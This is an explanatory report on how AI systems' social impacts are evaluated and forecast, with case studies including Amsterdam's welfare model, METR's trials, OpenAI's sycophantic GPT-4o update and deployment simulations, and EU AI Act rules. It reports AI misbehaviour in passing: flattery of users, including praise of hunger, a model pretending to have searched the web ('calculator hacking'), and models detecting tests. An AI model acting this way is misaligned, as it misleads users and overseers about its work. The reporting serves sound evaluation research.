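Allegheny County still uses its tool and has advised other places on adopting one, according to the Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A parent who reads it would not learn that the developers trained the model to predict removal by a judge rather than harm.

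## General-purpose models, which have no single intended outcome

The Allegheny tool does one job for one county, so researchers could choose outcomes that fitted that job. A general-purpose AI model is built for many uses, and its developer releases it without naming an outcome it should bring about. One person uses ChatGPT to write a cover letter, another asks it about a child's rash, and a third builds a tutoring app with it without OpenAI, its developer, knowing.

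Because a general-purpose model has no single intended outcome, assessors cannot list the people affected or the decisions at stake. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may not foresee many of the uses, and that fairness depends on the setting. If software mishears a dialect, the error does little damage in the notes of a staff meeting but can affect the judgment in a court case. The paper asks developers to disclose whom they supply and to study how design choices affect fairness, but not to guarantee fair outcomes. It asks deployers, who are closer to the users, to evaluate each application.

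Evaluators also have fewer non-users to compare with users as chatbots spread. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025, in a statement archived by Longterm Wiki. Suppose using any chatbot raises a student's test score by 10 points, and a trial offers a new chatbot to half the students, of whom 90 per cent use it. If nobody in the other half has a chatbot, the groups' average scores differ by 9 points. If 70 per cent of the other half already use a rival that works equally well, the difference is 2 points, and the trial needs about 20 times as many students to detect it. The trial would still measure what the new chatbot adds, but not the overall effect of chatbots on learning.

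### What developers test before release and measure afterwards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks on a new version of a model:

- Sets of test questions measure its ability in areas such as maths and coding, and its personality.
- Experienced staff talk to it at length and judge how it behaves.
- Safety tests cover mainly what a malicious user could do with it, along with its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
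- The most advanced models also go through red-teaming and tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.

For big launches, OpenAI publishes its safety tests in a report called a system card. Most of these tests show what a model can do, or what somebody could make it do, which helps forecast misuse. Only one of the tests, the A/B test, involves ordinary users.

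After release, researchers study what people use the models for. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Raman and colleagues cite, does this across the economy. Such studies show where to look for effects, but counting the people who ask for medical advice does not show whether their health improved. Incident reports reveal some harms, but usually not how common they are. Randomised trials are rarer. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, links to one that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran on the psychological and social effects of chatbots.

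*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers scored each for detail on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Scores ranged from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for one with enough detail for readers to understand it properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

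The method probably produced part of that gap. The researchers searched for outside papers on each topic and kept mostly peer-reviewed ones, while a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. The decline over time is more worrying, because it also appears within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though the first figure covers only four models.

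Interviews with ten people at organisations that develop models suggest why developers say little about bias and environmental effects. One called the environment "a touchy subject", and another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they depend on the developer to learn how much energy it uses and how its data workers were treated. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned those workers.

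The researchers scored how much detail each report gave, not whether its tests were sound. They also left out effects that depend on deployment, such as changes in trust or inequality. So a developer could score 3 on every topic without having measured its model's effects on people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users went through OpenAI's usual checks. The company rolled it out over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines praising hunger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night in response. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

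OpenAI's new version of the model had done well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please, but no test before release measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test compared two versions of the model with real users, but it was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it believes that the combined changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

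OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would test for sycophancy before release.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good.
- Some volunteers would try new versions early and comment on them.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Giving testers' doubts more weight is probably the most useful change, because a test for sycophancy will not catch the next unexpected fault. OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people acted on bad advice. Conversation records rarely show what people did afterwards, so a developer could learn more by keeping a few per cent of users, chosen at random, on the old version for a month and surveying users of both versions.

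### Human testers in the ARIA pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has piloted a programme called ARIA that includes people in its tests of AI applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications were chatbots that planned trips, planned meals or discussed television series without giving away the plot.

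NIST tested the chatbots with scripted prompts, with red-teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and with field testers who used them as they might at home. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. The testers filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators judged the conversations separately. The table shows NIST's (2025) scores for three of the chatbots, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk of invalid or unreliable output. Because each chatbot had a different task, the scores do not show which was best.

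| Test and who judged it | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red-teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The largest gap is for the meal planner, which annotators scored at 6.30 on the scripted prompts and field testers at 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults, that the model may perform poorly on scripted prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. They also warn that the high score comes from a small sample. A fairer comparison uses only the field tests, which annotators scored at 3.56 and testers at 2.03. Annotators were also harsher than testers on the travel planner, which would fit the idea that users overlook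 mistakes, since somebody planning a trip may not know that a bus route has closed.

Field testers judged the TV chatbot more harshly than annotators did. They found it unhelpful and incomplete, although the typical tester reported no spoilers. The chatbot may have been too cautious. Its rules also forbade withholding harmless information, and annotators found some rule violations in these conversations.

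The annotators are also fallible. In 111 of 741 initial judgements, they could not decide whether a chatbot had broken its rules. The pilot also did not measure effects on people's lives. Testers said how likely they were to cook the meal, but the pilot did not track whether they cooked it or whether it made them ill. NIST has since published a manual for planning similar tests, listed among its September 2026 publications.

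### Human uplift studies

The ARIA pilot could not show whether the testers would have planned better meals with a cookbook than with a model. A human uplift study can answer that kind of question. Researchers randomly choose who gets access to a model, give everyone the same task and compare how well the two groups do. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience running such studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six dealt with biology, and seven examined how much a model could help someone cause serious harm.

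In a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Ho and colleagues, people's plans for a biological attack were no more viable with a language model than with only the internet. Models have improved so much since then that this result offers little reassurance about current ones.

A trial published in June 2026 tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes and warn them of possible mistakes (Michigan Public, 2026). It took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, where the officers see patients without a doctor. Of the 103 officers, 52 had the tool and 51 used the same record system without it, according to ReachMD. Those with the tool made better clinical decisions and kept better notes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

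Paskov and colleagues list ten problems with such studies and sort them by the kind of validity they threaten. A study has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, internal validity if the model caused the observed difference, and external validity if the result holds elsewhere.

| Problem | Example | Validity at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The question does not fit the decision | The study measures how people do today, but the developer needs to know how they will do in two years | External |
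| The tasks cover too little | A model gives no help with one method of attack but might help with others | Construct |
| "Without AI" is hard to define | Programmers had autocomplete long before chatbots | Construct |
| The right participants are unavailable | Law students stand in for lawyers, and students for attackers | External |
| Skill with AI varies | A beginner gets little from a model but might get much more after six months | Internal, external |
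| The model changes during the study | An update makes it refuse requests it used to accept | Construct, internal |
| The groups mix | Comparison participants open a chatbot at home | Internal |
| Participants know who has the model | They work differently because they expect it to help | Internal, external |
| Reports leave out details | Readers cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week | External |
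| Results date quickly | Testing a newer model means recruiting new participants | External |

The interviewees suggested remedies for many of these problems. Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed version of the model, and researchers could train beginners or lend the comparison group laptops that block chatbots. Staged product releases could also supply comparison groups.

Another suggestion was to offer an amnesty at the end of a study, so that participants in the comparison group could admit to using a chatbot and researchers could exclude them. Excluding them could make the comparison group look better than it was if the people who cheated were the ones who found the task hardest. It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis and correct for the difference in chatbot use, as evaluators do when some people ignore a tool they are offered.

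### Four levels for products built on a model

A company or charity that builds a product on a general-purpose model usually has a specific purpose for it, so evaluators have an outcome to measure. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, divides the evaluation of such products into four levels, using a telephone or chat helpline for pregnant women as an example. The minimum requirements in the table come from the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which 30 experts helped to write. The questions about the helpline at levels 2 to 4 extend the paper's example.

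| Level | Question for the helpline | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does it pass a woman with danger signs to a nurse? | 30 to 50 model conversations, expert review, a pass mark and a safety measure |
| 2. Product | Do women come back after their first message? | Counts of first and repeated use, and an A/B test of improvements |
| 3. User | Do they learn the danger signs and go to their check-ups? | A measure of behaviour, a short survey, an early sign of harm and a check against outside data |
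| 4. Impact | Do fewer of them have serious complications than they would without it? | A large enough comparison group, and one version of the product or only a few |

At the first level, evaluators compare the helpline's replies with ideal ones and give up to five points each for relevance, empathy and completeness. In the example, a woman writes that she has had a headache and vomiting since the previous morning and cannot see properly. The helpline connects her to a nurse and scores 14 of 15 points, or 93 per cent. When another woman says her mother-in-law is angry with her, the helpline replies that this is not a medical matter and scores 67 per cent.

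An average of these scores can hide a dangerous mistake, so the separate safety measure is essential. If 49 replies score 93 per cent and one that misses the danger signs scores 20 per cent, the average is still 91.5 per cent.

Abrol and colleagues advise funders not to demand an impact evaluation too early. A helpline that gives wrong answers or goes unused is unlikely to improve anyone's health, and cheap tests can reveal either fault before anyone pays for a trial. Nava's benefits chatbot, for example, would have been a poor candidate for a large trial of enrolment because few people used it.

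The advice is sound as long as funders do not also postpone the planning. A funder could ask for baseline data and a hold-out group (people chosen at random to get the product later) from the start, then decide whether to pay for measuring final outcomes. The Center for Global Development also recommends a hold-out group and labels for each version.

### The first trials of final outcomes

The Kenyan trial also followed the patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of those whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. When PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced the trial, it said the aim was to find out whether AI could reduce missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that an earlier study by OpenAI and Penda Health, covering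 nearly 40,000 visits, found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool.

The two results are compatible. The trial had about 4,800 patients in each group, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer treatment failures to 0.8 points more, before allowing for clustering by officer. If the whole 16 per cent reduction in errors carried over to treatment failures, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and more after allowing for clustering.

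Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. One clinical officer told Michigan Public that the tool had prompted her to refer a baby with a heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a benefit like that might take months to show. The University of Birmingham describes the tool as safe, but the trial cannot rule out a modest increase in treatment failures. A clinic could still reasonably want the tool for the better notes and lower spending on antibiotics that ReachMD reports, if these are worth more than the tool costs.

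A trial in Nigeria had a clearer result. In June and July 2024, secondary-school students in Benin City attended after-school English sessions in which they used ChatGPT with a teacher's guidance. The organisers had picked them at random from those who were interested. After six weeks they did significantly better than the other students in English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, according to a summary that Human Progress republished. But the twelve 90-minute sessions also gave them 18 extra hours of supervised study. The trial shows that the programme as a whole worked. To find out how much ChatGPT contributed, researchers would have to give another group the same hours with a teacher but no chatbot.

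## How well forecasts made before deployment match what happens

Several of the ethicists' forecasts for Allegheny County's screening tool remain untested. There also seems to be no large audit of AI impact assessments, so nobody knows what share of their forecasts come true. The best evidence comes from older fields, where researchers have checked forecasts against results, and from a few AI systems that have both on record.

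### Environmental statements and the cost of regulation

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) tested 865 predictions from the environmental statements of 28 British projects against what happened after planners approved the projects. The researchers visited sites, interviewed people and read documents.

| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
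| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

Of the predictions that could be checked, 79 per cent were accurate or nearly so, but this figure may overstate the assessors' skill. If only one effect in ten turns out to be significant, an assessor who always predicts "no significant effect" will be right 90 per cent of the time but miss every significant effect. A hit rate therefore means little until it is compared with that of a simple default forecast like this one.

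There is less evidence from the United States, although federal law has required environmental impact statements for more than half a century. "Decision Making by Voluminous Speculation", a paper in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), examines the accuracy of American statements. A later proposal for transport research, *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, reports that there is still little or no information on how the predictions turned out.

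Forecasts of what regulations will cost tend to be too high. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

Some rules cost less than forecast because they cut pollution by less than regulators had expected, so the forecast benefits were probably too high as well. Harrington and colleagues attribute these errors to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of estimating how much firms would have polluted without the rule. Where each unit of pollution cost less to remove than expected, new technology was often the reason.

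Unbiased regulators could still produce twelve overestimates and six underestimates. Suppose a type of rule costs £80 million three times out of four and £160 million otherwise. The average cost is £100 million, so a regulator who forecasts that figure every time will be right on average but too high for three rules in four.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the closest real case to the invented city's fraud software. It screened new applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed worth investigating, which caseworkers had done before. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, age or gender.

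Amsterdam expected its welfare AI model to help it investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), one document included a forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Before piloting its welfare fraud model, Amsterdam ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one (Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found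 that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

The city then reweighted the past cases in the training data. Among applicants who had made significant errors, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. In its entry *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and picked out cases better than staff did.

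In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 live applications.

| Question | Forecast | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| How many applicants would the city investigate? | Fewer | More |
| How well would the model pick cases? | Better than caseworkers, with 20 per cent higher accuracy in internal tests | About as well as caseworkers |
| Whom would it wrongly flag more often? | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally | Dutch applicants |
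| Would it treat men and women alike? | Tests had shown more wrong flags for men | 22 per cent more wrong flags for women |
| How much money would it save? | €2.4 million a year | Unknown, because the city stopped |

In November 2023 the responsible city official ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

The training data explain part of the failure. More than half of the past cases in them merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. When fewer cases merit investigation, a larger share of the same model's flags are wrong. Suppose a model catches 70 per cent of the cases that merit investigation and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications merit investigation, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 70 per cent of its flags are right. If only 70 of the 1,000 do, it flags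 49 correctly and 279 wrongly, so 15 per cent are right.

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city had set the score needed for a flag too low and could easily have raised it. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low score does not explain why the bias changed direction. That change might be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 11 per cent of 800 women and 9 per cent of 800 men, the 95 per cent interval around the 2-point gap would run from about −1 to 5 points. If it wrongly flagged about three times as many women and three times as many men, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The city's project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped to show whether chance was the cause.

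The people the model would affect were the most sceptical beforehand. A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still opposed the experiment. In March 2022 it called the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Its members had feared discrimination, but Pulitzer Center does not report that anyone predicted the model would wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

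### Software developers who expected to work faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which almost everyone's forecast was wrong. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI.

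METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows the results of both trials converted into minutes, with 95 per cent intervals for the first trial and the intervals METR gives for the second.

| Forecast or measurement | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
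| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate after the first trial | 80 |
| **Measured, early 2025** | **119 (102 to 139)** |
| **Measured from August 2025, returning developers** | **82 (62 to 109)** |
| **Measured from August 2025, new developers** | **96 (85 to 109)** |

The developers still believed after the first trial that AI had saved them time. As in Colorado, users' impressions were a poor check.

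The slowdown applied to early-2025 tools used by people who knew very large projects well, and it is now out of date. The second trial suggests that AI saved time, but both of its intervals include no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true saving was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged other developers from taking part.

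A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, seven take 90 minutes and three take 20, so the average saving is 31 per cent. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 10 per cent.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Across three questions about the value of their work, the median reported gain ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The value figures are lower partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a data dashboard.

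METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Evidence from finished work also points to a growing effect. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. On 8 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that, by language models' estimates, would take an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved.

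The developers expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and those who returned a few months later saved about 18 per cent, though that estimate is uncertain. The original forecasts therefore look more reasonable than they first did. Forecasters can be right about how a technology will develop but wrong about its current version, so a deployer deciding whether to buy that version still needs to test it.

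### A sepsis model in hospitals

Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that predicts sepsis. Epic's documents reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where guessing would score 0.5. In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an accuracy of 0.63. The model set off alerts in 18 per cent of the stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

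Different definitions of sepsis probably explain part of the gap. Epic defined it largely by billing codes and when clinicians began treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A model trained on doctors' orders can score well by detecting cases doctors already suspect, but those alerts are of little use as warnings.

Epic's earlier sepsis model had reached hundreds of hospitals before the outside test at Michigan appeared. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing the definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' records before using it. The Michigan result is therefore weak evidence about the current version, which each hospital needs to check for itself.

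### Forecasting how a language model will misbehave

The AHA! study only listed possible harms. OpenAI has gone further by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave and then counting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove information that identifies the users.
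2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to count the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations.

The table shows four of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

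| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Simulating deployment before release is good at predicting the direction of large changes. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), 13 rates of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 over three launches. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, got seven right. Across all the launches studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

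But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The simulation came closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Rates changed a lot for 11 behaviours, and the simulation came closer for eight of those. Since developers don't know beforehand which rates will change, they need both the simulated rate and the previous model's rate, and should closely examine any behaviour where the two differ.

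The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

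Of the nine forecasts for forbidden content, six were too low, two were too high and one was right, so a developer who relied on them without correction would have expected a somewhat safer model than users got. If the forecasts are mostly too low again at the next launch, the developer can correct for it, which is a good reason to keep publishing both forecasts and results.

This check was stricter than most, but OpenAI did not keep its original predictions. It registered them on 6 March, before the release, then improved the method and replaced them on 20 April, before the team had looked at the results. Neither set was reliably more accurate than using the previous model's rates as the forecast.

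Outsiders can use the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, although the average error then rises from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI used these conversations to reproduce calculator hacking by an earlier model, GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use, so an independent auditor could probably have found the behavior.

Anthropic researchers and colleagues have tried to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the first answer is harmless. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add questions. This method uses more information than the rule of three, which uses only the number of clean cases.

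Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, which is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-million problem. But they checked the forecasts against more questions written by a language model, not against questions from real users.

### Why forecasts go wrong

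Unrepresentative test data caused the most visible problems in these cases. Amsterdam trained its model on cases that were far more suspicious than ordinary applications, and OpenAI's simulation did not fully match its live service. Assessors can find such problems before launch by running the system on live cases without using its outputs, or by simulating a model that is already in use and comparing the results with its actual record.

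Language models can behave differently when they detect a test, which complicates forecasts. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from traditional tests as tests. It also classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and almost the same share of simulated ones.

People change their behaviour once they have an AI system. Developers in METR's second trial chose different tasks because they had AI, and benefits caseworkers followed wrong suggestions. Only a test with real staff or users can reveal such changes, and it has to measure the right outcome, which OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update did not.

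*Rare events* escape even large tests. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

A failure that occurs about once in 10 million conversations would occur about 100 times on a service with a billion conversations. OpenAI says its method cannot measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it still needs red-teaming.

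In OpenAI's study, *changed use* (differences between old and new conversations) caused only modest forecast errors, but the study covered successive versions of one chatbot. A model that gains a new ability, such as making payments, will get requests that don't appear in old conversations.

*Optimism* is the hardest cause of forecast error to prove, because an honest forecaster can also be wrong. The best sign of it is that nearly all the errors favour the project. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) summarises a study of 27 rail projects and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Rail forecasts overestimated passenger numbers by 106 per cent on average, and nine out of ten were too high. They were no more accurate than forecasts from 30 years earlier, which suggests that better methods alone do not fix the problem.

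Forecasts are more likely to be too optimistic when the project's sponsor makes them, but independent forecasters can be too optimistic too. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result of METR's trial had nothing to gain from it, and they were even more optimistic than the developers. A record of how similar projects turned out would probably help more than independence, but AI has few such records so far.

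### When an assessment prevents the harm it forecasts

If assessors warn of a harm and the deployer acts on the warning, the harm may never occur, and the forecast then looks wrong even though it helped prevent the harm. Counting such forecasts as mistakes would favor assessments that deployers ignored over those they acted on.

If assessors can always claim that a mitigation prevented a harm they forecast, the harm's absence can never show that the forecast was wrong. They should therefore make two forecasts for each harm, one with the mitigation and one without it. Evaluators can then look for evidence of what would have happened without the mitigation.

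For software, they can often get that evidence cheaply. Suppose the invented city changes its fraud tool to remove the gap its tests had found, with 8 per cent of honest claims flagged for people born abroad and 4 per cent for others. Once the new version is live, the city can run the old one silently on the same claims:

| Honest claims flagged by the old version (born abroad, others) | Honest claims flagged by the new version (born abroad, others) | Likely explanation |
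|---|---|---|
| 8%, 4% | 4%, 4% | The change prevented the harm |
| 4%, 4% | 4%, 4% | The forecast was wrong, or claims have changed since the tests |
| 8%, 4% | 8%, 4% | The forecast was right and the change did not work |

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports results for the original and adjusted models on both the test applications and the pilot applications. If the original model, like the adjusted one, wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants in the pilot, its bias against foreigners in the tests was a poor guide to live use. If it still wrongly flagged more foreigners, the adjustment prevented that harm but went too far. However, investigators may never have examined the applications that only the original model would have flagged. A city could settle that by checking a random sample of them, without consequences for the applicants.

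Evaluators cannot run a human safeguard silently in the background, but it usually leaves evidence in the records. If investigators prevented false accusations, the files should contain wrong flags that they caught. If there were neither false accusations nor caught errors, the danger probably never arose. Introducing the safeguard in some offices before others gives stronger evidence, provided the harm is mild enough for some offices to wait.

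The prevention argument applies only to harms that turned out smaller than forecast. It cannot explain why Smart Check failed to reduce investigations, why developers in early 2025 were slower than they expected, or why calculator hacking was 21 times as common as OpenAI had forecast. In the AI cases with numbers, most of the important errors were forecasts that overestimated benefits or underestimated harms.

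## What governments require before and after deployment

Deployers discover errors like these only if they measure results after deployment. Most governments with rules on AI ask for a forecast before a system goes into use and for monitoring afterwards. They seldom require anyone to determine what would have happened without the system.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in areas such as hiring, school admissions, policing and public benefits, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

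If the invented city were in the EU, its fraud software would probably be high-risk, because it affects whether people keep a public benefit. The city would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using it. Under Article 27, which RGPD's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended, this duty falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on any deployer that uses AI to judge people's credit or price their life or health insurance. The assessment has six parts:

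- the work process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- how staff will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the result to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, using a form that the European Commission's AI Office has to design. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. The market surveillance authority does not have to approve the assessment, so the city could start using the software once it had filed the form.

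None of the six parts covers the benefit the deployer expects. The city would have to describe the risk to honest households, but it would not have to say how much more fraud it hoped to find. An evaluator could later use the document to check for harms, but not to judge whether the software had achieved its purpose.

The European Parliament wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its impact on fundamental rights, but the final negotiations limited the duty mainly to public bodies. The duty is in Article 27 of the AI Act and does not yet apply to anyone. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, and that national governments and public bodies may go further. If this reading is right, a country could also require its councils to collect baseline data and set up a comparison group.

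A 2026 amendment reduces duplicate work by letting deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, wherever it already covers what Article 27 requires. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that deployers could use this as a shortcut and narrow the assessment to data protection. For example, the city's data protection assessment might cover the handling of claimants' records in detail but barely address missed rent.

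The provider, meaning the developer or whoever sells the system under its own name, does most of the work the Act requires after deployment. Article 72, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Deployers must also monitor the system and warn the provider of any risk to health, safety or rights. The monitoring does not cover police forces' sensitive operational data, as the European Commission's *Recital 155* explains, so the provider of a policing tool may learn less about how it performs in use.

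Providers must also report serious incidents to the authority. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the time limits, which run from the day the provider or deployer learns of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if somebody has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

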